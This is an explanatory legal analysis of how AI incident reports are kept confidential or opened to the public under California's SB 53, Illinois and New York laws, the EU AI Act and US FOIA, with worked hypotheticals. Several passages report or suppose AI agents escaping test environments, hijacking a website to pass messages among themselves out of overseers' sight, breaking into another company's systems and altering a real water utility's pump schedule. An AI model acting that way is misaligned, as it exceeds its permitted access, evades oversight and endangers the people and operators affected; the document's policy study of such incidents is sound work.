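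Under the Public Records Act, an agency that releases an exempt incident report to one member of the public usually loses the right to withhold it from others. The agency keeps that right when it shares the report with another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential. SB 53 doesn't require such an agreement, but the Office has good reason to ask for one.

The Office can also warn people without releasing the report. In June 2027, for example, it could tell warehouse operators that a particular model sometimes ignores stop commands and that they should keep someone near the power switch. The exemption applies to the report itself, and SB 53 has no general rule against officials using what they learn from it. The Office might still hesitate, because companies that had relied on the word "confidentially" would object.

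It is less clear whether a court can order the Office to produce a report. The injured worker can already seek Larkfield's copy, but she might also want the Office's if she suspected that Larkfield had given the state a different account. The Public Records Act doesn't change the rules of discovery, so the exemption doesn't settle the question. The Office's best defense would be section 1040 of California's Evidence Code, a privilege for information that officials acquired in confidence. Unless another law forbids disclosure outright, the judge would weigh the need for secrecy against the worker's need for the evidence. The wording on the portal would help the Office show that it had received the report in confidence.

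Larkfield may publish its report because the exemption binds only government. SB 53 also encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum in their transparency reports. But a company that publishes only the favorable facts risks violating the act, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

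Some incidents may never be reported to California. The Office may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent reporting standards, and a developer that follows it counts as complying with SB 53, even if the federal rules don't require a report to California. Incidents reported only to the federal government would fall under federal records law, and they could be missing from the state's annual totals, which cover incidents that the Office has reviewed. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If Larkfield ran a model for a federal agency under a contract that forbade it to discuss failures, it could argue that it owed the state no report.

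### How the secrecy terms changed in 2025

California's constitution gives the public a right to see the writings of public officials. A law that limits this right must include findings that identify the interest it protects and explain why that interest needs protecting. The California Legislature met this requirement in one sentence, stating that all three kinds of confidential document may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

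The finding concerns only what reports might contain, but the exemption covers every report, including those with nothing dangerous in them. The finding also omits trade secrets, which appear in each of the act's other tests. A newspaper could argue that secrecy for harmless reports has no constitutional basis, but a court would probably uphold the exemption because its wording is plain.

The constitution also requires courts to read limits on access narrowly, which could matter more for other documents in the same file than for the report itself. SB 53 exempts "a report" but doesn't mention the Office's notes on the report or its later emails with Larkfield. To withhold those, the Office might need another exemption, such as the Public Records Act's catch-all for records where the public interest clearly favors secrecy.

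In July 2025, a few months before SB 53 passed, the bill put the attorney general in charge of the reporting system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services, which can't sue under the act, and only the attorney general can seek penalties. The change partly separated the office that receives a company's report from the one that might punish the company, somewhat like NASA's role in aviation. But California didn't include a use restriction like the one in NASA's arrangement, so the Office can forward Larkfield's report to the attorney general at any time.

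The most direct change to confidentiality came in September, when the bill dropped a requirement that companies publish, subject to redaction, their risk assessments for models they used internally. This left only confidential summaries to the Office, available to a few officials with a need to know. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among several changes made to answer the bill's opponents.

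Other changes on the committee's list reduced the information the state would receive. Lawmakers limited certain categories of critical safety incident to events that cause harm, which excluded many near misses. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The audits would have let someone outside both the company and the government check the company's account. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, although some groups may not have had time to respond to the last amendments.

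By contrast, one change broadened the definition of catastrophe. The July version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final act lowered the first figure to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

### New York and Illinois

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 more closely. Illinois then passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which copies much of SB 53 word for word. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

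| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Critical safety incident | Four forms | California's definition | California's definition |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |

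Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's 72-hour window is much shorter than California's. Illinois law is also clearer about when the reporting period begins. Larkfield's engineers had grounds for a reasonable belief by June 4, so its Illinois report is due on June 7, at least nine days before California's. Larkfield has to file in Illinois even though the accident happened in California, because the Illinois duty covers any critical safety incident involving one of the developer's frontier models, wherever it occurs.

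The 72-hour deadline is therefore the effective one for a company that operates nationally. Several states will then hold the same report, each under its own records law. If one state releases its copy, withholding the others will do little to keep the report confidential.

Companies report incidents to an emergency office in California and to a department that regulates banks and insurers in New York. In Illinois, they send every report directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under the state's act. A company whose report could reveal wrongdoing will probably be more guarded in Illinois, and its lawyers may insist on sending the same guarded text to every state.

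The confidentiality clauses in California and Illinois are close relatives, with a few differences:

| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from public requests | Incident reports, risk assessments from internal use, employees' reports | The same, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers |
| Documents that officials may pass on | Incident reports and employees' reports | Incident reports |
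| First aggregated report | January 1, 2027 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Contents of that report | Incidents | Incidents, other safety information and suggested changes to the law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois may have left employee reports unprotected by mistake. Its exemption covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. Section 30 only makes the act's duties additional to those under other laws. A judge would probably treat this as a drafting error and protect the reports anyway, but an engineer deciding whether to write to the state would have to rely on that. The Illinois General Assembly could fix the problem by changing the section number.

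The Illinois law includes the audits that California dropped. From 2028 a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor, who is bound by a confidentiality agreement, can read the unredacted versions of what the company has published, although the company may require that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. State officials can ask for access to the report, but they too get a redacted version, so they see less of this material than the private auditor does.

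The public will wait longer for figures from Illinois. The act gives no separate start date for incident reports, so that duty seems to begin on January 1, 2027. The first aggregated report isn't due for another two years, so an incident in the first week of 2027 might not appear in the state's published record until the end of 2028.

### What the November 2026 recommendations would change

On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for strengthening California's AI laws. A state agency prepared them with four outside experts and consulted the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

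- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use.
- Companies would report more safety incidents.
- Companies would prepare verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

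The announcement doesn't specify which additional incidents companies would report, but it refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Most of these cases injure nobody, so they are hard to fit into SB 53's definition. State officials found that the best-known one, involving OpenAI, fell below the threshold. Two months earlier, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* had recommended that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. If California intends something similar, the Office would receive many more reports.

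The announcement also proposes no change to who may read the reports. Public access to the new reports would depend on how lawmakers drafted the expansion. If they widened the definition of a critical safety incident, the existing exemption would cover the new reports, because it applies to every report of such an incident. If they created a separate category for near misses, those reports would be open to public requests unless lawmakers added another exemption or an existing one applied. Adding an exemption would require new findings under the constitution, and lawmakers could use the occasion to let the Office release the harmless fields.

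A shutdown plan that explains how to switch off a model under attack might also show an attacker what to disable first. SB 53's exemption wouldn't cover such plans because they are neither incident reports nor risk summaries. Companies could redact the plans under the existing rule if they had to publish them as part of their safety frameworks. If companies filed the plans only with the state, lawmakers would have to decide who could see them.

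None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes office. The first aggregated report is due that month, so lawmakers may be able to judge how informative it is before they decide what to change.

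## Secrecy duties and public access under the EU AI Act

California's law lets officials withhold an incident report, while the EU's AI Act requires officials to keep some of what they learn confidential, even if nobody asks for it. But the EU's general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, lets a journalist request almost anything in the European Commission's files. No court appears to have ruled on how the two laws apply together to AI incident reports, so any answer has to rely on their wording and on older cases about other industries.

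### Who reports to whom, and from when

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of such a model to send the AI Office "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them" (as quoted by act legal), and to inform national authorities "as appropriate". The AI Office is part of the Commission, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that any reference to the Office legally means the Commission.

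Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents to a market surveillance authority, normally in the country where the incident occurred. This authority is the national regulator that checks whether products are safe and lawful.

In July 2026 the EU added a third route. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model usually reports to the AI Office instead. Larkfield would report there if it sold a hiring tool based on its own model, while a small company selling the same kind of tool based on Larkfield's model would report to a national authority. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

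| Who reports | Who receives the report | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Provider of a high-risk system based on another company's model | National authority | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as toys |
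| Provider of a high-risk system based on its own model | Usually the AI Office | December 2, 2027 for listed uses |

Under the original timetable, the Article 73 duty was to start on August 2, 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives. The 2026 amendment did not change that date, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Article 73 seems to bind nobody until those rules apply.

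Older products may be exempt for much longer, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A single unit sold before then exempts later copies of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never have to report an incident under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

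The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's main rules. If Larkfield's robot broke a worker's arm in a German warehouse, Article 73 would probably not apply directly, even in 2029. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The articles it has to carry over include Article 73 but not Article 78 on confidentiality, so machinery law's own secrecy rules would presumably govern those reports. Larkfield might still have to report to the AI Office under Article 55, because it also made the model.

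### Deadlines and contents

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers sign to show how they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for what Article 55 requires "without undue delay".

| Incident | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Unlawful conduct harming people across several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
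| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | A complete report, with no fixed date | An update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

Article 73's reporting deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident, while the Code's run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that takes three weeks to trace a failure at a hospital to its model can therefore still meet the Code's deadline.

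Signatories to the Code report far more than California's four fields. They report when the incident began and ended, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, how they responded, and what they recommend that authorities do. They also provide a root cause analysis, including the inputs to the model and any safeguard that failed, and any data on near misses that may be connected. The file on a serious incident could therefore include details of near misses that were not reportable on their own.

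In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who describes incident reports as "not just a tick-box" and asks for precision about remedies. The Commission's files are therefore likely to contain much more information useful to attackers or rivals than California's do.

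The Commission released a separate template for high-risk systems, along with draft guidance, on September 26, 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the guidance clarifies definitions, gives examples and explains how the duty relates to other laws. The law firm Freshfields points out that the guidance covers only Article 73. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but no final version seems to have followed.

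Some worrying incidents don't fit either route. In the German wiki case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. TNW points out that nobody demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied. Article 55 also takes effect only when a company puts a model on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

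### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Under Article 78(1), the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (organizations that certify products) and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation" must respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in carrying out their tasks. Those bound include the outside experts and auditors whom the AI Office may appoint.

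artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* lists five interests that these people must protect "in particular", which means that others may count too. An incident report could affect all five.

| Protected interest | Example |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code | How Larkfield's monitoring works |
| Effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits | Which of Larkfield's records officials plan to examine |
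| Public and national security | Prompts that still get past the safeguards |
| Criminal or administrative proceedings | Evidence against a gang that misused the model |
| Classified information | A failure on a defense ministry's network |

Officials could interpret the second interest broadly, arguing that publishing any report would make companies less forthcoming and so make the Act harder to implement. The legislature's own explanation is narrower. The European Commission's *Recital 167* reproduces that explanation from the preamble, which justifies confidentiality by the need for "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities and doesn't mention encouraging candor from companies.

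The confidentiality duty has an exception for trade secrets, taken from Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. Article 5 protects people who disclose a trade secret while exercising freedom of expression or to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It also protects employees who tell their workplace representatives what those representatives need to know, and disclosures that serve other legitimate interests recognized by law. An official who exposed a cover-up at Larkfield could cite the exception against a claim that the evidence was a trade secret. But it applies only to the first interest the duty protects, so the official might still have breached the duty by harming an investigation. The exception also gives journalists a defense for publishing a secret but no right to receive one.

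Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and use their powers, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. An authority investigating a scheduling failure at a hospital should therefore not demand every patient's conversation with the chatbot. Because the limit applies to what officials request, it does not stop a company from volunteering too much.

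Deletion protects companies and patients but could destroy the record researchers need. A single incident may look trivial until a similar one occurs four years later. Under the Code, developers keep their own documentation for at least five years, so a company might still have the details of an incident after the authority has deleted them.

Paragraph three covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. If the information concerns a biometric, policing or migration system used by police, border or asylum authorities, and disclosing it would endanger public and national security, an authority must first consult the national authority that supplied it and the agency using the system. The paragraph does not require their consent. The exchange excludes sensitive operational data, such as details of a live police investigation.

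When a police or migration agency develops such a system itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises. Market surveillance staff with the right security clearance can inspect it or obtain a copy. If they only read the documentation on site, a public request to the market surveillance authority would probably fail because the authority would have no document to release.

Article 78(4) preserves authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, and companies' duties to provide evidence under criminal law. An authority can therefore warn hospitals about a dangerous model even if the underlying report is confidential. A developer also cannot use Article 78 to withhold a report from prosecutors who are entitled to it.

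Under the fifth paragraph, the Commission and EU countries may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". California might struggle to qualify without making extra promises, because its law doesn't forbid officials from releasing reports.

Under a restriction added by the 2026 amendment, information that the AI Office collects with its new investigative powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so the Commission could not use it to build an antitrust case. The Office could still use it to fine Larkfield, because enforcing the Act is one of those purposes. The restriction covers only information collected under the article on investigative powers. The duty to report incidents is in a different article, so on a strict reading the restriction does not protect the incident report itself.

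### A journalist asks the Commission for a report

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses Larkfield's general-purpose model to schedule operations. In March 2027 the model cancels 40 urgent operations, and two patients suffer lasting harm. Larkfield reports to the AI Office within 15 days, explaining which instruction triggered the failure and admitting that engineers had seen the same fault in two earlier tests. A journalist in Brussels asks the Commission for a copy of the report.

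Regulation 1049/2001 lets EU citizens and anyone living in the EU request documents that an EU institution holds, including documents it received from others, without giving a reason. Article 78 of the AI Act doesn't cancel that right. When a sector's secrecy rules overlap with the access law, the EU's courts try to apply both consistently, and neither automatically takes priority.

The Commission has 15 working days to answer, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. It normally consults Larkfield, unless the answer is already clear. Larkfield can object but has no veto. If the Commission decides to release the report anyway, Larkfield can ask the EU's General Court to stop it.

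The Commission then checks the exceptions. Those for public security and personal privacy are absolute, so the Commission doesn't weigh them against the public interest in disclosure. The exceptions for commercial interests and for investigations don't apply if that public interest is overriding. To rely on any exception, the Commission ordinarily has to show a foreseeable, not hypothetical, risk of real harm. If an exception covers only part of the document, the Commission must release the rest.

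| Part of Larkfield's report | Main obstacle | Likely result if the Commission reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' medical details | Privacy | Withheld |
| The instruction that triggered the failure | Public security, if others could exploit it | Withheld, at least until a fix |
| How the scheduling system works inside | Commercial interests | Withheld, unless the public interest is stronger |
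| Dates and type of harm | An open investigation, at most | Released |
| The two earlier tests | An open investigation and commercial interests | Disputed |

Larkfield would argue that revealing the tests would damage its reputation and therefore its business. The journalist would reply that the law protects commercial interests, which do not include keeping every embarrassing fact secret. She would have a good argument once any investigation had ended, because a rival learns little of commercial value from knowing only that a test failed.

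The investigation exception doesn't automatically apply to an incident report, because filing one doesn't in itself start an investigation. After the wiki report, the Commission said only that it remained "in close contact" with OpenAI, and TNW noted that the Commission had announced no enforcement step. To rely on this exception, the Commission would have to identify the inquiry that disclosure would harm and explain how.

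### Presumptions of confidentiality

The Commission can sometimes refuse access to a document without reading it line by line, because the EU's Court of Justice has allowed it to presume that disclosing certain classes of document would do harm. The Court accepted this for state aid files in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), for merger files in *Éditions Odile Jacob* (2012), for proceedings against national governments in *LPN and Finland* (2013) and for cartel files in *EnBW* (2014). The Commission also doesn't have to release the harmless parts of a document covered by a presumption. If a presumption applied, the journalist would be in the same position as a newspaper in California, where the exemption covers the whole report.

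The state aid, merger and cartel rulings relied partly on rules that limited file access to certain parties. If outsiders could get the same files by asking, those limits would have little effect. The 2026 amendment creates a similar rule for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A company facing a decision may see the Office's file under negotiated terms, subject to other people's business secrets, but not confidential information or the authorities' internal documents. The Commission could cite this rule to argue for a new presumption.

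The argument is weaker for an ordinary incident report. The amendment's rule concerns enforcement proceedings, but a company files its report before any begin, and often none follow. The rule applies to AI systems, whereas Larkfield reported the Lyon incident as the maker of a general-purpose model. The Court also treats presumptions as exceptions to a right of access and reads them narrowly.

A case about medicines is a better precedent for the journalist. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report. The Court held that an agency may examine a document individually even where a presumption might be available. It upheld the release, with some redactions, because the company had not shown specifically how disclosing the remaining passages would harm it. The Commission would therefore be free not to use a presumption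 for AI incidents, even if the courts recognized one.

The journalist can try to rebut the presumption by showing that it doesn't cover this report or that an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The Court held in *LPN and Finland* that general appeals to transparency aren't enough. Her case would be stronger if she showed that other hospitals use the same model, that Larkfield hasn't warned them, and that they could protect patients if they knew what had happened. The Commission might answer that warning the hospitals directly would protect patients equally well. If so, publicity would add little safety. Her remaining argument would be accountability, because a warning to hospitals wouldn't tell the public about the two failed tests.

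If the Commission refuses, she has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider. It again has 15 working days to reply and can extend that by another 15. After a second refusal, she can sue in the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticize the Commission but not overrule it. A lawsuit can easily take more than a year. Even if she wins, the court usually annuls the refusal and the Commission has to decide again, which is of little use to a hospital that must decide this week whether to switch off the model.

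She could also wait and ask again. The exceptions last only as long as the document's contents justify them, and generally for no more than 30 years, although those protecting commercial interests can sometimes last longer.

### Requests to national authorities

Regulation 1049/2001 covers requests to EU institutions. Requests to a national authority fall under that country's law, so the same report could be public in one country and secret in another. Sweden has had a right of access to official documents since 1766, with exceptions for business information. Germany's federal freedom of information law allows access to business secrets only with the company's consent. Ireland's law requires officials to weigh commercial sensitivity against the public interest.

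Article 78 binds authorities in all three countries, but it doesn't necessarily make everything in their files secret. In *Baumeister* (2018), an investor who had lost money in a fraud asked Germany's financial regulator for its documents on the company responsible. EU law put the regulator under a duty of secrecy much like the one in Article 78. The Court of Justice held that the duty covered only information that was not public and whose disclosure would probably harm the company, other people or the system of supervision. The Court added that business secrets at least five years old have normally lost their protection, unless the company shows that they still matter to its commercial position.

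If courts read Article 78 the same way, a national authority couldn't refuse a request merely because the document was an incident report. The analogy is imperfect because the two laws use different wording, and "would probably harm the company" could cover a great deal. But the authority would at least have to give a reason connected to the report's contents.

Requesters may also be able to get around a restrictive national law by applying to the Commission. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. A journalist refused by a German authority could ask the Commission for whatever that authority had sent. Germany could object, but under the Court's rulings only on the basis of an exception in Regulation 1049/2001.

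This automatic onward sharing is another difference from California, where officials may keep a report to themselves. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's separate reporting scheme for software flaws, officials may delay sharing a notification with their counterparts in exceptional circumstances, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The AI Act has no comparable provision for delay, even for a report that includes a working exploit.

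### What authorities must or may publish

The AI Act does not require authorities to publish incident reports or summaries of them. Unlike California law, it does not require annual totals either, so the public may never learn how many serious incidents companies have reported.

The Act imports a general rule from the EU's law on market surveillance. Article 17 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to work with "a high level of transparency" and to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting users. The 2026 amendment extends this rule to the AI Office when it supervises AI systems. This duty leaves authorities to decide what is relevant. An authority that received three reports about the same hiring tool could publish a notice naming the tool and the problem. If it decided that users didn't need to know, outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

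National authorities must also take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report under Article 73. If those measures include a recall, customers will learn of the incident even if the report itself stays confidential, though they may not learn its cause.

The clearest publication duty applies at the end of enforcement. When the AI Office accepts binding commitments from a company or rules on whether its AI system broke the law, it must publish the decision, including the company's name, the main content and any penalty, while protecting confidential information. This duty seems to cover decisions to close a case without finding a violation. If an incident never leads to formal proceedings, there is no decision to publish. The duty also applies only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such.

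Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code's incident measures include no similar commitment to publish, so Larkfield could comply fully with the Code without telling anyone outside government about Lyon.

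### Too little publicity, or necessary secrecy?

The wiki incident is the critics' best example. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but refused to say when. As TNW points out, whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay" depends on the timing, so without the date the public can't judge whether the company obeyed the law or the Commission enforced it. It is hard to see how releasing the date would harm any interest that Article 78 protects, unless the Commission was already considering a penalty.

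Outside researchers discovered that incident after both OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had missed it. This suggests that outsiders can find failures that companies and regulators overlook, and they could probably find more if they knew what earlier incidents looked like. A description of the kind of website the agents had used would help researchers look for similar cases without showing anyone how to cause one, so they may not need the full reports.

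Other critics want better checking of companies' claims, whether or not more information is made public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter warns that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. If officials could reliably test a company's account, the public would have less need to see the evidence, though it would still have to trust the officials.

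Defenders of secrecy can argue that a single leak could make every authority more reluctant to share reports, which may pass from one country's authority to the Commission and on to others. An investigation can also suffer if the company learns from the press what officials already know. And since a report can lead to a fine, publishing it early might damage a company's reputation before the company can defend itself.

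Vague definitions strengthen this last argument. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of the terms defining a "serious incident" are unclear. A cautious company may therefore report events that turn out not to qualify. If the Commission published every report as soon as it arrived, that company would look more dangerous than a rival that had reported nothing.

These are good reasons to withhold names and details while an investigation is open, but not to withhold the number of reports, the types of harm or the average delay in filing. That information can be published without identifying a company if enough companies report. With only a few large developers, some figures would have to cover a whole year or combine several categories to avoid identifying them.

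According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The AI Act would allow the Commission to publish a summary of the answers without confidential details, but doesn't require it to.

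## Reports to the US federal government and the Freedom of Information Act

The US federal government has no equivalent of SB 53 or the EU's reporting duties. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that one of its AI agents broke out of a test and into someone else's computers. Developers tell federal agencies about some of these incidents anyway, and officials are pressing them to report more. Whether the public can read the reports depends on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law on requests for federal records, and on which agency has a copy.

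### A demand without a law behind it

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and several other unintended actions by its models. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's leaders as warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated.

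The statement isn't binding. Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can create a legal duty to report, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15. It did assign Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems, but that process will also be voluntary unless Congress acts. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the meeting started a 120-day period for the task force's work, which ends in mid-February 2027.

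Refusing to take part could still hurt a developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, a licensing regime for advanced models, so a developer that hides an incident from officials might need their goodwill a month later. Filing a misleading report is also risky, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime even if the statement was voluntary.

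The task force may since have softened its position. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a November meeting at which the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report incidents. The evidence is thin, because this is a software vendor's news item that relies on an unnamed official. If the account is right, agencies that adopted the advice would promise leniency to companies that report. That promise wouldn't bind state attorneys general or people suing for damages, and it wouldn't keep a report secret.

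### The October 2026 key practices

The day after the task force's meeting, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

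*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. For example, if an agent empties a bank account on its own initiative, the event is primarily a control incident, but not if a criminal tricks the agent into doing it, because the trick is then the main cause. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

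These definitions are much broader than California's. A control incident doesn't require an injury or an outside victim, so the visa applications would probably qualify. But the agencies haven't described the category consistently. In its press release, NSA (2026) refers to actions "with real-world impacts", and a company that read only the press release might conclude that an escape confined to its own network didn't count.

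The number of reports could be very large. Many researchers at the leading companies think that hundreds or thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer of 2026, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The agencies advise each company to set its own criteria for severity and list severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could treat the same escape differently.

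Practices 8 to 10, on reporting, advise companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Separating these tasks is sensible because the owner of a website needs to know which accounts an agent used and the public doesn't. Hoefer notes that the document creates channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to all three agencies. An earlier practice advises companies to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents to the company.

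A voluntary document cannot change who may read the reports. The agencies marked their guidance "TLP:CLEAR", the most open label in the Traffic Light Protocol, which security professionals use to tell recipients how widely they may share information. A company could mark its incident report "TLP:RED", the most restrictive label, but the protocol's labels have no effect on freedom of information laws.

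### A FOIA request to three agencies

Suppose that in January 2027 Larkfield tests an agent on a practice copy of a water utility's control panel. When the copy fails to load, the agent finds the real panel, logs in with a password posted online, and changes a pump schedule. The utility's staff reverse the change before anyone loses water. In a report to NIST, the NSA and CISA, Larkfield explains how the agent got in and admits that the agent had tried the same thing in an earlier test. A journalist asks all three agencies for the report.

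A journalist who requests a document under FOIA doesn't need to give a reason. Each agency has 20 working days to decide, or 30 in unusual circumstances, though many requests take far longer. An agency must release any part that it can reasonably separate from exempt material. Since 2016, it has been able to withhold exempt material only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. FOIA is therefore closer to the EU's line-by-line approach than to California's exemption for whole reports. If the journalist appeals within the agency and loses, she can sue, and a federal judge can order the agency to release the document.

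If the task force itself collects the reports, journalists may not be able to request its copies under FOIA, which doesn't cover White House bodies whose only function is to advise and assist the president. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), a federal appeals court put a task force on deregulation in this category even though cabinet members sat on it. If Michael instead runs the new process from his office at the Pentagon, which is subject to FOIA, journalists can at least request the reports.

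FOIA has nine exemptions, of which six matter here.

| Exemption | What it protects | What it might cover in Larkfield's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified national security information | Officials' analysis of how an agent could attack water systems |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | Depends on the agency |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | How Larkfield's monitoring works |
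| 5 | Internal government deliberations | Officials' notes about the report, but not the report |
| 6 | Personal privacy | Names of engineers and utility staff |
| 7 | Law enforcement records, if release would do certain kinds of harm | Possibly most of the report during an investigation |

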